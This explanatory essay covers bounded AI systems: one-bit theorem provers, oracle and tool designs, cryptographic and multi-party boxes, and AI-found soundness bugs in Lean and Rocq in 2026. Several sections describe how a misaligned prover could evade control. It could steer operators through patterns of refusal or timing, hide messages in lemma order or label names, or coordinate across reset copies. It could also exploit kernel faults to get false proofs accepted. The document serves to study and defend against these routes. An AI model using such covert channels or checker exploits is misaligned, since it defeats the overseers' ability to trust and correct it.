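# Bounded AI systems for research: theorem provers, sandboxed programmers and simulators

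## What is limited in a bounded AI system

A bounded AI system is one whose builders deliberately confine its possible effects to a chosen task and place, such as a program that searches for mathematical proofs and can return nothing else. Interest in such systems comes from the worry that a very capable AI with mistaken aims and wide reach could do irreversible harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the aims could go wrong. Developers may specify a goal badly, because nobody knows how to list everything that would be unacceptable, just as legislators struggle to write laws without loopholes. A system may also learn a different goal from the one its developers had in mind and still behave well in every test, because both goals lead to the same actions in those tests. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with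 almost any goal, so a capable system whose goal is slightly wrong might act to prevent its own correction.

Some researchers accept that an AI system's aims may be wrong and propose limiting what it can do, rather than working on the aims until they are right. Bengio and colleagues list measures that include giving an AI knowledge of only one field, reducing the set of actions it can take, and keeping it from planning far ahead. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues more broadly for stopping short of superintelligence and building something else. A practical advantage of such limits is that an engineer can inspect many of them, such as a missing network connection, whereas nobody can yet determine a system's aims from its internals with much confidence.

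### Five places to set a limit

The builders of a theorem prover, a sandboxed programmer or a simulator can limit its knowledge, its aims, its output channel, its tools and actuators, and its time and computing power. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a given mathematical statement, and a proof assistant (software such as Lean, in which people write proofs that a machine can check) accepts or rejects the proof. A sandboxed programmer writes and runs code in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to other systems. A simulator predicts how something such as a protein or a storm would behave, and it controls no equipment.

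Knowledge is easiest to limit in simulators and provers. A protein model needs sequences and structures, and a prover needs axioms and earlier theorems; neither needs facts about people. A sandboxed programmer needs more, because software serves human purposes and its documentation describes them. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, explains why such limits can be effective even if nobody understands how a neural network works inside. Information missing from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be missing from its outputs. A system can infer some things it was not given, but none could work out a Wikipedia article from physics data that contain no language. The limit also applies to groups of systems, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have. This argument is reassuring for a model given only protein data, but it does not help with a prover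 built on a language model trained on much of the web. A model trained only on science falls somewhere between.

Builders can also limit what a system pursues. They can reward the prover for proofs that the checker accepts, the programmer for code that meets a specification (an exact statement of what the program must satisfy), and the simulator for predictions that match measurements. Drexler argues that tasks of this kind, finite in scope and duration, give a system no reason to seek power or protect itself, because those subgoals help only with goals that extend into an indefinite future. He also describes a case that complicates this argument, from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. The narrow aim of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The aim of proving a theorem could justify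 a similar use of resources unless something else limits the effort.

The output channel is the route by which information leaves the system, and engineers measure its capacity in bits. A message of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ different forms. A prover that reports only whether the checker accepted its proof sends one bit per question. If it returns a proof of ten thousand characters, at eight bits each, it can send up to 80,000 bits. A simulator that returns a whole number between 0 and 999 needs about ten bits. A programmer that returns a megabyte of source code can send up to eight million bits, and the code can also act when someone runs it. A narrower channel leaves less room for the system to persuade people or conceal a flaw, but it also gives people less to learn from.

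An actuator is any device or connection through which a system acts on the world, such as a robot arm or an internet account. The prover needs only its checker, and the programmer needs only a compiler and some test machinery inside the sandbox. The simulator needs no actuators unless it is connected to a laboratory robot. Bengio and colleagues use the word "affordances" for the extent of an AI's possible actions, and point out that a person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent. A sandboxed AI can still affect the world through its operators, who read its output and may act on it. Internet access allows far more than it appears to, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

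The remaining limits are on time and computing power. Operators can stop the prover after an hour, cap the number of processors in the sandbox, fix the number of steps in a simulation, and wipe the memory after every job. A cap on resources directly addresses the problem of Minsky's chess player, whatever its goal. Wiping the memory keeps a system from carrying a plan from one job to the next, and Drexler observes that digital hardware makes this easy because the part that stores experience can be separate from the part that performs the task. These limits mainly hinder the prover and the programmer, since hard problems often require long searches.

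### Direct effects, indirect effects and narrow interfaces

A system's direct effects are the changes it can make without any person acting on its output. Its physical footprint is the hardware, rooms and equipment it can directly affect. A prover's footprint may be a single server. If a chemistry simulator is connected to a robot that mixes reagents, its footprint grows to include the robot, the reagents and the room, though its predictions stay the same. Indirect effects are changes that occur because people, or machines they set to work, use the output. If software executes the output immediately, without a person deciding to, that software is better counted as an actuator and its effects as direct.

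Sandboxes and a lack of actuators limit only a system's direct effects. A sandboxed simulator can still predict a structure that people then use to make a medicine or a poison.

Bounded systems also differ in whether the limit lies in the model or in its interface. A narrow model is capable in only one field, while a narrow interface lets a model, perhaps a very general one, return only one kind of output. Two theorem provers can look identical from outside even if one is a small network that can produce only formal proofs and the other is a general language model whose output must pass through a proof checker. If that restriction fails, the small network can do little else, but the general model may be able to write malware or win an argument.

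Builders also can't simply turn the general model into the narrow one. Yudkowsky (2017) explains in *Limited AGI* that a general system has no separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can set its abilities in the two areas at different levels. Drexler is less concerned about broad knowledge. A translation program benefits from knowing history, chemistry and psychology, but it still only turns one string of text into another. Both can be right, since Drexler describes what a system does while its task and interface stay in place, and Yudkowsky describes what remains inside it. Most of the notable research results that AI produced in 2026 came from general models behind narrow interfaces, and the interface is nearly all that limits those models.

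### Oracles, tools and services

According to the *Oracle AI* entry on the discussion site LessWrong, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle AI" for a system that only answers questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling such a system and finds considerable challenges even with that limit.

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) instead distinguishes tools from agents by whether they act on their calculations. Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising an organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his account, both tools and agents first calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays a summary of the calculation, including the likely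 intermediate outcomes and other actions that score well. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes and shows the best one, which the driver may ignore. IBM's Watson answered aloud on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but could equally well have listed its candidate answers with their scores. Karnofsky also insisted that a tool is different from an oracle, which other writers had pictured as a system with wants of its own, either trapped in a box or built to wish to be helpful. He argued that a tool has no wants and therefore no reason to deceive.

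Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, replied that the summary obscures most of the difficulty. The best action for a hard problem will look less like a route on a map than a list of commands to type and emails to send, and people can judge that list only through the machine's own description of it. If the machine grades its descriptions by how people react, it will favour those that win approval, whether or not they are accurate. Armstrong added that a plan people would halt halfway achieves little and so ranks low, which moves plans that nobody will stop in time towards the top of the ranking.

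A commenter under the post replied that Karnofsky's tool only reports which plans would lead to a high P and does not try to bring one about. That is a fair reading of Karnofsky, but it leaves open whether anyone can build a very capable planner that way. Armstrong's point about summaries is much weaker where a machine can check the output directly. Much of the appeal of theorem provers is that nobody has to trust a prover's description of its proof.

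Drexler's 2019 report extended the idea from single systems to an economy of them. Its unit is the AI service, which Shah (2019), in a summary of the report, defines as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". Developing a new service is also such a task, so a large enough collection of services could in principle do anything a general agent could. Shah doubted that the collection would stay competitive, because in deep learning a single system that learns the whole job has tended to outperform one assembled from parts. Shah also thought the argument did not account for systems that keep learning or planning while in use.

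In a comment under the summary, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, made a different point, that nothing in the bound stops a planning service asked for a way to cure cancer from producing a plan that involves human extinction. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan rather than the service, and thought they would be easier to deal with there, but could not say why. In the terms used above, the bound covers the direct effects of planning and leaves the indirect effects to whoever carries out the plan. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated.

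### The Bounded AI proposal

The fullest statement of the idea under its present name is Mateusz, in *Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis. It starts from a phrase of Adam Shimi's, who described alignment as the problem of dealing with an impact on the world that is of unknown size and that nobody can interrupt. If nobody can guarantee that such an impact will be good, perhaps people can build systems whose impact is bounded and interruptible. The proposal therefore asks about the size of a system's effects and about the chance of stopping them, once for effects inside the chosen domain and once for effects outside it. For a sandboxed programmer one might fill in the four cells like this:

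| | How large can the effects be? | Can people stop them in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | The system can write or delete any file in the sandbox | Yes, by halting it and restoring an earlier copy |
| Outside the domain | No direct effects while the sandbox holds; indirect effects depend on who uses the software | Only in part, once other people have installed it |

A system counts as bounded if the four entries are enough to infer that using it will not cause unacceptable damage. People must understand the domain well enough to reason about what could happen there, so a clean safety record is not enough. Mateusz accepts that this excludes automating AI safety research as a whole, but leaves room for subtasks that people can reliably oversee or verify.

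The table rests on the conjecture that AI systems confined to a "Goldilocks Zone" of abilities can safely supply the key benefits that people hope for from superintelligence. The zone lies between two thresholds in the space of possible combinations of AI abilities. A system above the lower threshold can deliver a good part of those benefits, while the abilities of a system above the upper one combine into a catastrophic risk.

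The evidence for this conjecture is thin. The post's best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which removes some bottlenecks in biology and will not cause a catastrophe by itself. AlphaFold shows that useful narrow models exist, which is a much weaker claim than the conjecture. The post also cites the uneven abilities of models in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 answered doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally. Nobody designed that gap, and Mateusz concedes that it is unclear how long such gaps will last.

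The zone may be missing for software. One ability the post would forbid a software-writing agent is deliberately inserting backdoors, which are hidden ways into a program. A programmer good enough to find and close backdoors knows how to make them, so the model alone can hardly be both useful and safe in this respect. The post partly answers this problem by distinguishing a model from the joint system around it. A monitor or filter can limit what the joint system does, provided that the model is not capable enough to get around it. One deliberately odd proposal in the post is to train a scientist AI only on Sumerian texts and pass its output through a weaker translator that refuses everything except medical research.

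Mateusz ends by asking how big the zone is and whether it exists at all. For any particular system, the answer depends on whether the limits hold and whether what remains is worth having. Making a system easier to contain tends to make it less useful. Another commenter under Armstrong's 2012 post sketched a mathematical oracle that knows only axioms, a target statement, its own code and an idealised computer, and that returns to its initial state after each problem. Someone replied that such a system would discover only abstract mathematics, and would become interesting once people gave it some physics, and dangerous once they gave it enough information about the Earth and its inhabitants. The LessWrong entry *Relevant limited AI* describes an extreme case, a prover whose only output is one bit. It may well be containable, but nobody has a plan for saving the world with it. A bounded system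 that fell short of that but made research faster could still be worth building.

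## Theorem provers that return only a checked answer

A theorem prover that returns a single bit is about as strict as a bounded system can be while still doing any work. Using one takes four steps:

1. People write a mathematical statement in a formal language, which makes its meaning exact.
2. The AI, inside a sealed computer, searches for a proof and passes what it finds to a proof checker.
3. The checker outputs 1 if it receives a valid proof before a deadline, and 0 otherwise.
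4. The operators read the bit and destroy the proof without looking at it.

Yudkowsky arrives at this design through a dialogue in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* on Arbital, a site for explanations of mathematics and AI safety. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics.

In the dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways for it to do more. Alice seals the computer in a chamber on the Moon, with no robots and only one radio link for the answers. Bob points out that the currents in its transistors also affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. Alice adds three layers of simulation and withholds all information about the hardware, so the AI can't work out how its computations affect those waves. It could still manipulate the people who read its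 answers, so Alice tells it nothing about people. Bob replies that it might deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits the answer to a few bits and controls when it comes out, because the timing of an answer can also carry a message.

Very little can now leave the chamber, and Alice proposes asking the AI which of two policies would better get the world out of danger from AI. Bob objects that nobody could trust the answer, because an AI with the wrong aims would name whichever policy suited it, and one bit is enough for that. Alice therefore limits the AI to submitting proofs of predetermined theorems in ZF to a verifier, which outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work but thinks it is now useless.

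### Why checking leaves the AI little choice

The policy question and the theorem both have one-bit answers, but the AI has far more control over the first because it can name either policy. It can make the checker return a 1 only if the statement has a proof, and whether a proof exists was already settled when people wrote the statement. A hostile AI and a helpful one would therefore produce the same 1, and the hostile one could only withhold it by submitting nothing or nonsense. This makes a 1 as trustworthy as the checker, whose possible faults are a separate problem. A 0 means only that the checker received no valid proof, so the statement may still be true.

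The same arrangement works for any question whose answer has a certificate, meaning data that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. Computer scientists say a yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives factoring a large number and solving a Sudoku as examples. Finding the solution may take a very long time, but anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute.

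Proofs fit this definition if people limit their length. Aaronson traces the idea to a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, about deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols in a system such as ZF. A computer could try every string of *n* bits, but there are 2ⁿ of them, and for *n* = 1000 the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ended. Checking one string of a thousand bits takes almost no time. In the one-bit prover, the AI searches for a proof by any method, and the checker only has to check what it finds.

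Plenty of mathematical software offers no such protection. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, describe computer algebra systems, which solve equations and compute integrals, as primitive oracles for mathematics. Users generally have to trust their results. Sarma and Hay recommend connecting these systems to theorem provers, partly because a more general AI could exploit flaws in the algebra systems to give answers that are hard for people to verify.

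### Proving a "no"

A completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof, for every unsolvable puzzle of any size, that it has none. If a prover can certify only "yes", its operators cannot tell from a 0 whether the answer is really "no".

Interactive proofs, which date from the mid-1980s, replace the written certificate with an exchange of messages between a verifier and a prover. The verifier has limited computing power but can use random numbers. The prover has unlimited computing power, but the verifier does not trust it. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) defines a problem as having an interactive proof if some prover can convince the verifier with high probability whenever the answer is "yes", and no prover can convince it with more than a small probability when the answer is "no".

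Aaronson illustrates this with a wizard, Merlin, who wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of ten thousand points differ by more than the labels on their points. Listing every relabelling would take more space than the observable universe contains, but Arthur can check Merlin's claim with almost no computing. He secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. Merlin can always tell if the networks differ, but has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy then contains no clue. The chance of guessing correctly *k* times in a row is 1/2ᵏ, so his chance of fooling Arthur for a hundred rounds is less than one in 10³⁰.

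Arthur also learns nothing except that the networks differ, since Merlin only names the network Arthur has just picked. The method fails if Merlin can see Arthur's choice. For a sealed AI, the random numbers must therefore come from hardware the AI cannot read. A checker that shares a processor with the AI may not meet that condition.

The theorem IP = PSPACE states that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This class includes perfect play at Hex or Reversi on a board of any size. It also includes confirming a "no" answer to any NP question, because a computer can try the possible certificates one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. A sealed AI could therefore prove that a certificate does not exist, with only the verdict leaving the box.

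The theorem guarantees that a convincing prover exists, but not that it is practical to run. The standard construction shows only that the prover can compute its replies with a polynomial amount of memory, and this may still take exponential time. An AI might find a proof of a theorem but be unable to carry out the conversation that shows no shorter proof exists.

### Extracting a whole answer

People usually want the proof or the design itself, and a long series of one-bit answers can supply it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the method in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), which imagines a hostile genie in a bottle that can speak only through a filter. The owner asks whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until the filter reports a success. The owner then asks whether any proof of that length begins with 0. If none does, the first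 bit must be 1. The owner finds each remaining bit in the same way and ends up with the alphabetically first of the shortest valid proofs. There may be billions of valid proofs, but the genie does not choose which one the owner gets.

That is true only if every "no" is honest. The genie must give the filter a proof to get a "yes", but it can produce a "no" by staying silent. If some valid proofs begin with 0 and others with 1, the genie can steer the search towards those beginning with 1 by staying silent about those beginning with 0. By doing this at every position, it can lead the owner to any valid proof it likes. A commenter under the post suggested that it might choose the first one containing a harmful message.

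Christiano had hoped to prevent this with incentives. The owner summons a new genie for each question, releases it if it supplies a proof and destroys it if it fails. A genie that cares about its own release above all has no reason to stay silent. Commenters answered that if genies valued control of the world more than release, those that reasoned in the same way could all follow one plan without communicating, each expecting the others to do their part. Christiano at first defended the scheme, arguing that people could build an AI that cared about nothing more than its immediate reward. He later withdrew it in a note in the post, writing "This scheme doesn't work at all".

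Requiring a proof of every "no" deals with the problem without relying on what the AI wants. The question "what is the shortest, alphabetically first proof?" has a single correct answer, and an AI that must prove each step can return only that answer or nothing. But this may be much harder than proving the original theorem. Christiano expected that a hundred clever people could prove the Riemann hypothesis, then unproven, in a hundred years. He very much doubted that they could prove they had found the shortest proof.

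The number of questions is easier to reduce. Asking about every length and every bit takes about two questions per bit, or 160,000 for a proof of 80,000 bits. Christiano describes a method that would need only about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. The first 40 or so find the length by repeated halving, since 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. The owner then adds random conditions, each of which rules out half of all possible proofs. If there were *N* valid proofs, about *N*/2ᵏ remain after *k* conditions, and another 40 questions find the value of *k* at which only one is left. The filter can then release that proof whole. The owner gets a random valid proof instead of the alphabetically first one. The method again depends on honest "no" answers, because a false "no" would stop the search while several proofs remained.

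Even if the extraction works perfectly, the operators are still responsible for what they ask for. As Christiano acknowledged, if nearly every object that meets a specification is dangerous, the alphabetically first one probably is too.

### Worked example: the factors of 8051

Factoring avoids the difficulty with "no" answers, because both "yes" and "no" answers have short certificates. Suppose someone wants the smaller factor of 8051, which is 83 × 97. It can't be larger than the square root, which is a little under 90, so there are 88 candidates, from 2 to 89. Each question "is there a factor greater than 1 and at most *k*?" can halve the range, so seven questions are enough, since 2⁷ = 128 is more than 88.

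| Is there a factor of at most ... | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| 45? | No | 46 to 89 |
| 67? | No | 68 to 89 |
| 78? | No | 79 to 89 |
| 83? | Yes | 79 to 83 |
| 80? | No | 81 to 83 |
| 81? | No | 82 and 83 |
| 82? | No | 83 |

To certify the "yes", the AI gives the checker 83, and the checker divides by it. To certify a "no", the AI gives the full prime factorisation, 83 × 97. The checker multiplies the two numbers and confirms that both are prime, which a computer can do quickly, and that both are larger than *k*. A whole number has only one prime factorisation, so there can be no smaller factor.

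In this case the checker would reject a false "yes" or a false "no", so the AI can't use either to steer the search. For each question, it can only give the true answer with its certificate or fail to answer.

### Refusal and delay

The AI can still send information by failing to answer. If the operators end the run at the first refusal, the AI can refuse at any one of the seven questions or at none, which gives eight possible histories and can carry 3 bits. If they continue after a refusal, the AI can answer or refuse each question separately, which gives 2⁷ = 128 patterns and up to 7 bits. The difference grows with the length of the run. If the operators extracted an 80,000-bit answer at one question per bit, the AI could send up to 80,000 bits through refusals if they always continued, but only a little over 16 bits if they stopped at the first one.

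The timing of an answer can carry more information than the answer itself. If the operators can see, to the second, when an answer appears during a ten-minute run, the AI can choose among 600 moments and send over nine bits with a single "yes". Christiano's remedy is to accept messages only during the first ten minutes and to report the result at exactly ten minutes, even if the AI finishes earlier. This closes the timing channel, but the operators must choose the deadline before they know how hard the problem is. If the deadline is too short, an honest AI will fail on hard problems, and the operators can't distinguish that from refusal. A longer deadline delays every easy answer.

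The operators can limit refusals by fixing all their questions in advance. For 8051, they could ask for the seven binary digits of the smaller factor, which are 1010011, and release either all seven or nothing. That leaves only two possible outcomes, so the AI controls one bit. More simply, the checker could release the prime factors in increasing order, since exactly one such list can pass. The operators can't remove the last bit, because an AI may be unable to solve the problem.

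A research programme is harder to fix in advance, because the next theorem to ask about depends on whether the last one was proved. The operators could plan what to ask after each possible result, but twenty questions would produce about a million branches. If they choose as they go, a pattern of refusals could steer them from one line of work to another, even if every answer they received was correct.

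Resetting the AI after each question, a proposed safeguard that Sarma and Hay list, does not rule this out. Two copies of the same AI may still reason their way to the same plan, which was the objection to Christiano's genies. Operators can also set problems of known difficulty and stop using any AI that fails ones it should be able to solve. In the factoring example, a late refusal would be very suspicious, because the AI already needed both prime factors to give its first "no". But nobody knows how hard it is to find a proof for an open problem in mathematics, so operators can't tell whether an AI that returned nothing was unable or unwilling to answer.

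### Readable proofs and suggested theorems

The count is much higher if the operators read the proof, because an author can write a valid proof in many ways. Twenty lemmas that do not depend on one another can appear in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, enough to encode 61 bits. If the proof also contains a hundred labels, their first letters can spell out a hundred-letter message, and the checker will accept it because names do not affect validity. Software could rename the labels and sort the lemmas before anyone reads them. It could not easily remove the choice of argument, and the argument is the part of the proof that mathematicians most want to see.

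Christiano warned that a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis might contain an encoded threat that tricked its readers into giving the AI more influence. The AI would need a good understanding of people to do this, so the amount of information a prover can send to its readers matters most for provers built on general language models.

Letting the AI suggest theorems widens the channel further. Late in Yudkowsky's dialogue, Alice proposes that the box could show people the outline of an AI design, with a proof that it has some desirable property. Bob worries that the outline could contain a trap that the property doesn't cover. The proof would show that the theorem is true, but not that it is the right one to rely on, and the AI would have chosen it from a vast number of true statements. When people fix the statement first, they make that choice themselves.

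### Christiano's encrypted box

All these counts assume that information leaves the box only through the checker. But a computer also gives off heat and radio waves that vary with what it is computing, which was Bob's first objection to the chamber on the Moon. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposes handling this with fully homomorphic encryption. As Gentry explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (2010), this lets a worker without the secret key process encrypted data and return a result that is still encrypted.

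The operators encrypt the AI's program and run it encrypted. The AI's answer comes out encrypted, and the checker examines it without decrypting it. The operators then decrypt one bit, which tells them whether the answer passed, and decrypt the answer only if it did. Christiano argues that the AI can have no detectable effect on its surroundings in the meantime, because an observer could use such an effect to tell an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. The argument depends on the encryption being as hard to break as cryptographers believe, and on the operators keeping the secret key well away from the AI, since computations that use the key can leak it.

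An encrypted box, like a plain one, needs questions with only one valid answer, because encryption does not make the decrypted answer any safer to read. Christiano notes that if a problem has several valid solutions, the AI can still influence people by choosing among them.

It is also extremely slow. According to *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), homomorphic encryption makes a computation between a thousand and a million times slower, and multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers takes about nine seconds. A ten-minute proof search would therefore take between a week and nineteen years. The post is mainly about encrypting the whole training of an AI, a much larger job than running a finished prover, but the slowdown makes both impractical for a large model.

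*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) replaces this encryption with secure multi-party computation, a technique from the 1980s that splits a program among at least three computers. To hide a number, the operators draw a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each computer one point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the number, since a line through it could cross the axis anywhere, but any two points together reveal it. The computers can add hidden numbers by adding their points, and can multiply them if they also exchange some messages, which is enough to run any program. The secrecy does not depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. In a demonstration on the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, the split version took about three times as long as the ordinary one.

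The method fails if two of the computers leak their points to each other. Hidden signals have passed between machines up to 87.5 metres apart, and *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, though it notes that even this may not be enough. Distance also slows the computation, because many multiplications have to wait for messages to travel between the sites.

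## Whether the proof checker can be trusted

The operators of a one-bit prover learn only whether a checker accepted its output, so an AI that could fool the checker could get a 1 for any statement, true or false. The risk seemed remote when people wrote the proofs, because they wanted their proofs to be right. In 2026 AI models began finding faults in the checkers, some serious enough to let a false theorem through.

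### The kernel

A proof assistant's kernel is the part that accepts or rejects proofs. In Lean, every statement is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense, and a proof is an expression of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When a longer proof applies this function to an expression, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with A. If the two match, the result counts as a proof of B. The kernel goes through the whole proof this way, then compares the resulting type with the theorem's statement.

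People and AI systems rarely write these expressions out. They use tactics, which are programs that build the expressions for them. *Trust*, a guide for Lean's users, explains that nobody has to rely on a tactic, even a long one full of mistakes, because the kernel checks whatever it builds. If the kernel is also small, a few experts can read all of it. That was the main reason for thinking a small kernel was enough.

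A single fault can make a proof checker unsound, meaning that its kernel can be made to accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a prover that gets such a proof accepted can go on to prove anything.

Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than that of the older assistant Coq, now named Rocq, partly because of what *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes as "periodic news of unsoundnesses" in Coq. The Lean 4 kernel then gained features for speed, including arithmetic on large numbers, nested data types and a direct way of reading one field of a data structure. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. People have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other assistants, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

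### What else has to work

Even with a perfect kernel, users would still have to trust other things, including the logic it implements. Logicians have shown that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent together with an assumption that certain very large infinite sets exist. If Lean's logic is consistent, a Lean proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would be enough to show that the conjecture is true. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and Lean could prove that by trying every pair of primes below it, which would contradict the proof of the conjecture. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that theorems of this form need only a consistent logic, while others need the stronger guarantee that whatever the logic proves is true.

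Anyone can add a new axiom to a Lean file, and an unfinished proof counts as an axiom too. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and a sound result should depend on none beyond the three standard ones.

The compiler matters if a proof relies on compiled code, rather than the kernel, to do a calculation. The security company Trail of Bits exploited this to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean's definition of a function that cuts up text gave one answer and the compiled version gave another. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's theorem. The kernel had not failed, and the proof's list of axioms included an extra one for the compiled calculation, so an operator who allowed only the three standard axioms would have rejected the proof.

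The kernel is itself a program, so it depends on supporting software called a runtime, which manages its memory, and on a library for large numbers. Since September 2026, Lean can't be built with old versions of GMP, the library it normally uses, because their bugs could make Lean unsound in rare cases. The operating system, memory chips and processor have to work as the kernel's authors expected. The formal statement must also mean what people think it means, and no checker can confirm that.

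### The faults of 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with tips from experts, found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The Lean result could reflect the limits of the model as well as the strength of the kernel. By July other people were finding faults in Lean with the help of AI. Patrick Hulin found the first, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a hostile program could exploit this fault only from inside the same process as the kernel, where the program already had cruder ways to cheat.

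A more serious case followed within days. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. The "disproof" passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey wrote separately in Rust. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account that they had a fix ready an hour later.

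In September the developers fixed three more bugs that made it possible to prove False, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models, reported all three. The table draws on the Lean release notes for July and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

| Fix released | Part that failed | What would have caught a false proof |
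|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A check on variables inside one kind of definition | Checking the proof again in a separate process |
| 28 July | The handling of nested data types | An up-to-date copy of nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel's memory of which expressions it had found equal | nanoda |
| 14 September | The test of whether an expression is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, another checker; nanoda had the same fault |
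| 14 September | The runtime's count of how many places still use an object | Any kernel not built on Lean's runtime |

At least two of these faults were in features that Lean 4 added. The Collatz proof exploited a fault in the handling of nested data types, and the faulty test for propositions controlled when fields could be read.

This casts little doubt on mathematics that people have already formalised, because the September faults all required a specially constructed input, which nobody writes by accident. A sealed AI with unknown aims could write one deliberately. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, divides proof attempts into honest and malicious ones, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

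### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

For such proofs the manual recommends a tool named comparator, which works as follows:

1. People write a challenge file containing the exact theorem, with a gap where the proof should go.
2. The AI submits a solution file, and comparator builds it inside a sandbox, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while Lean processes it.
3. Comparator exports the finished proof as plain data and takes it out of the sandbox.
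4. One or more kernels check that data. Comparator also confirms that the theorem and every definition behind it match the challenge, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, counts a problem as solved only when comparator accepts the proof. Some provers use a weaker check. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) compile each proof and then ask a second language model whether the theorem has changed or the first model has cheated. The second model may catch tricks nobody has listed yet, but it can make mistakes that an exact comparison of the original and proved statements would not.

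Exporting the proof prevents code in the AI's file from reaching the kernel, which protects against many faults. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) lists five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and only two of the five could get past comparator. One of those was the Collatz bug, whose false step was in the proof itself and so survived the export.

The developers have also added checks inside the kernel. When someone defines a new data type, the kernel generates rules for reasoning about it, and since September it has checked those rules as if they came from an untrusted source. It also will not compute extremely large numbers unless the user raises the limit, because a short proof could otherwise make it fill the computer's memory.

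Lean now comes with five kernels: the official one, nanoda, lean4lean and two newer ones, con-leche and con-ron, which the manual describes as verified. A kernel is verified when somebody has proved that it accepts only valid proofs. Some checker had to accept that proof too, and the proof does not cover the runtime that the kernel runs on. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a fault like September's memory bug could affect it even if the proof about its source code is correct.

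### When two checkers are better than one

Suppose each of two checkers would accept one false proof in a thousand. The chance that both accept the same one is

P(A and B accept) = P(A accepts) × P(B accepts, given that A does).

Suppose proof checkers A and B each accept one in 1,000 false proofs. If their faults are independent, both accept one in a million. If B also accepts a tenth of the false proofs that A accepts, both accept one in 10,000, which is 100 times as many.

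Checkers for Lean do share faults. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs many checkers on the same tests, had 36 checkers and 97 invalid proofs in late November 2026. Nine of the checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, though none of the five that come with Lean did. Nanoclo, written in Rust, accepted two invalid proofs, and lazylean, written in C++, accepted the same two and one more. If their faults were unrelated, the chance of that overlap would be about one in 1,550. Some parts of Lean's logic are probably hard to get right, so different programmers make mistakes in the same places.

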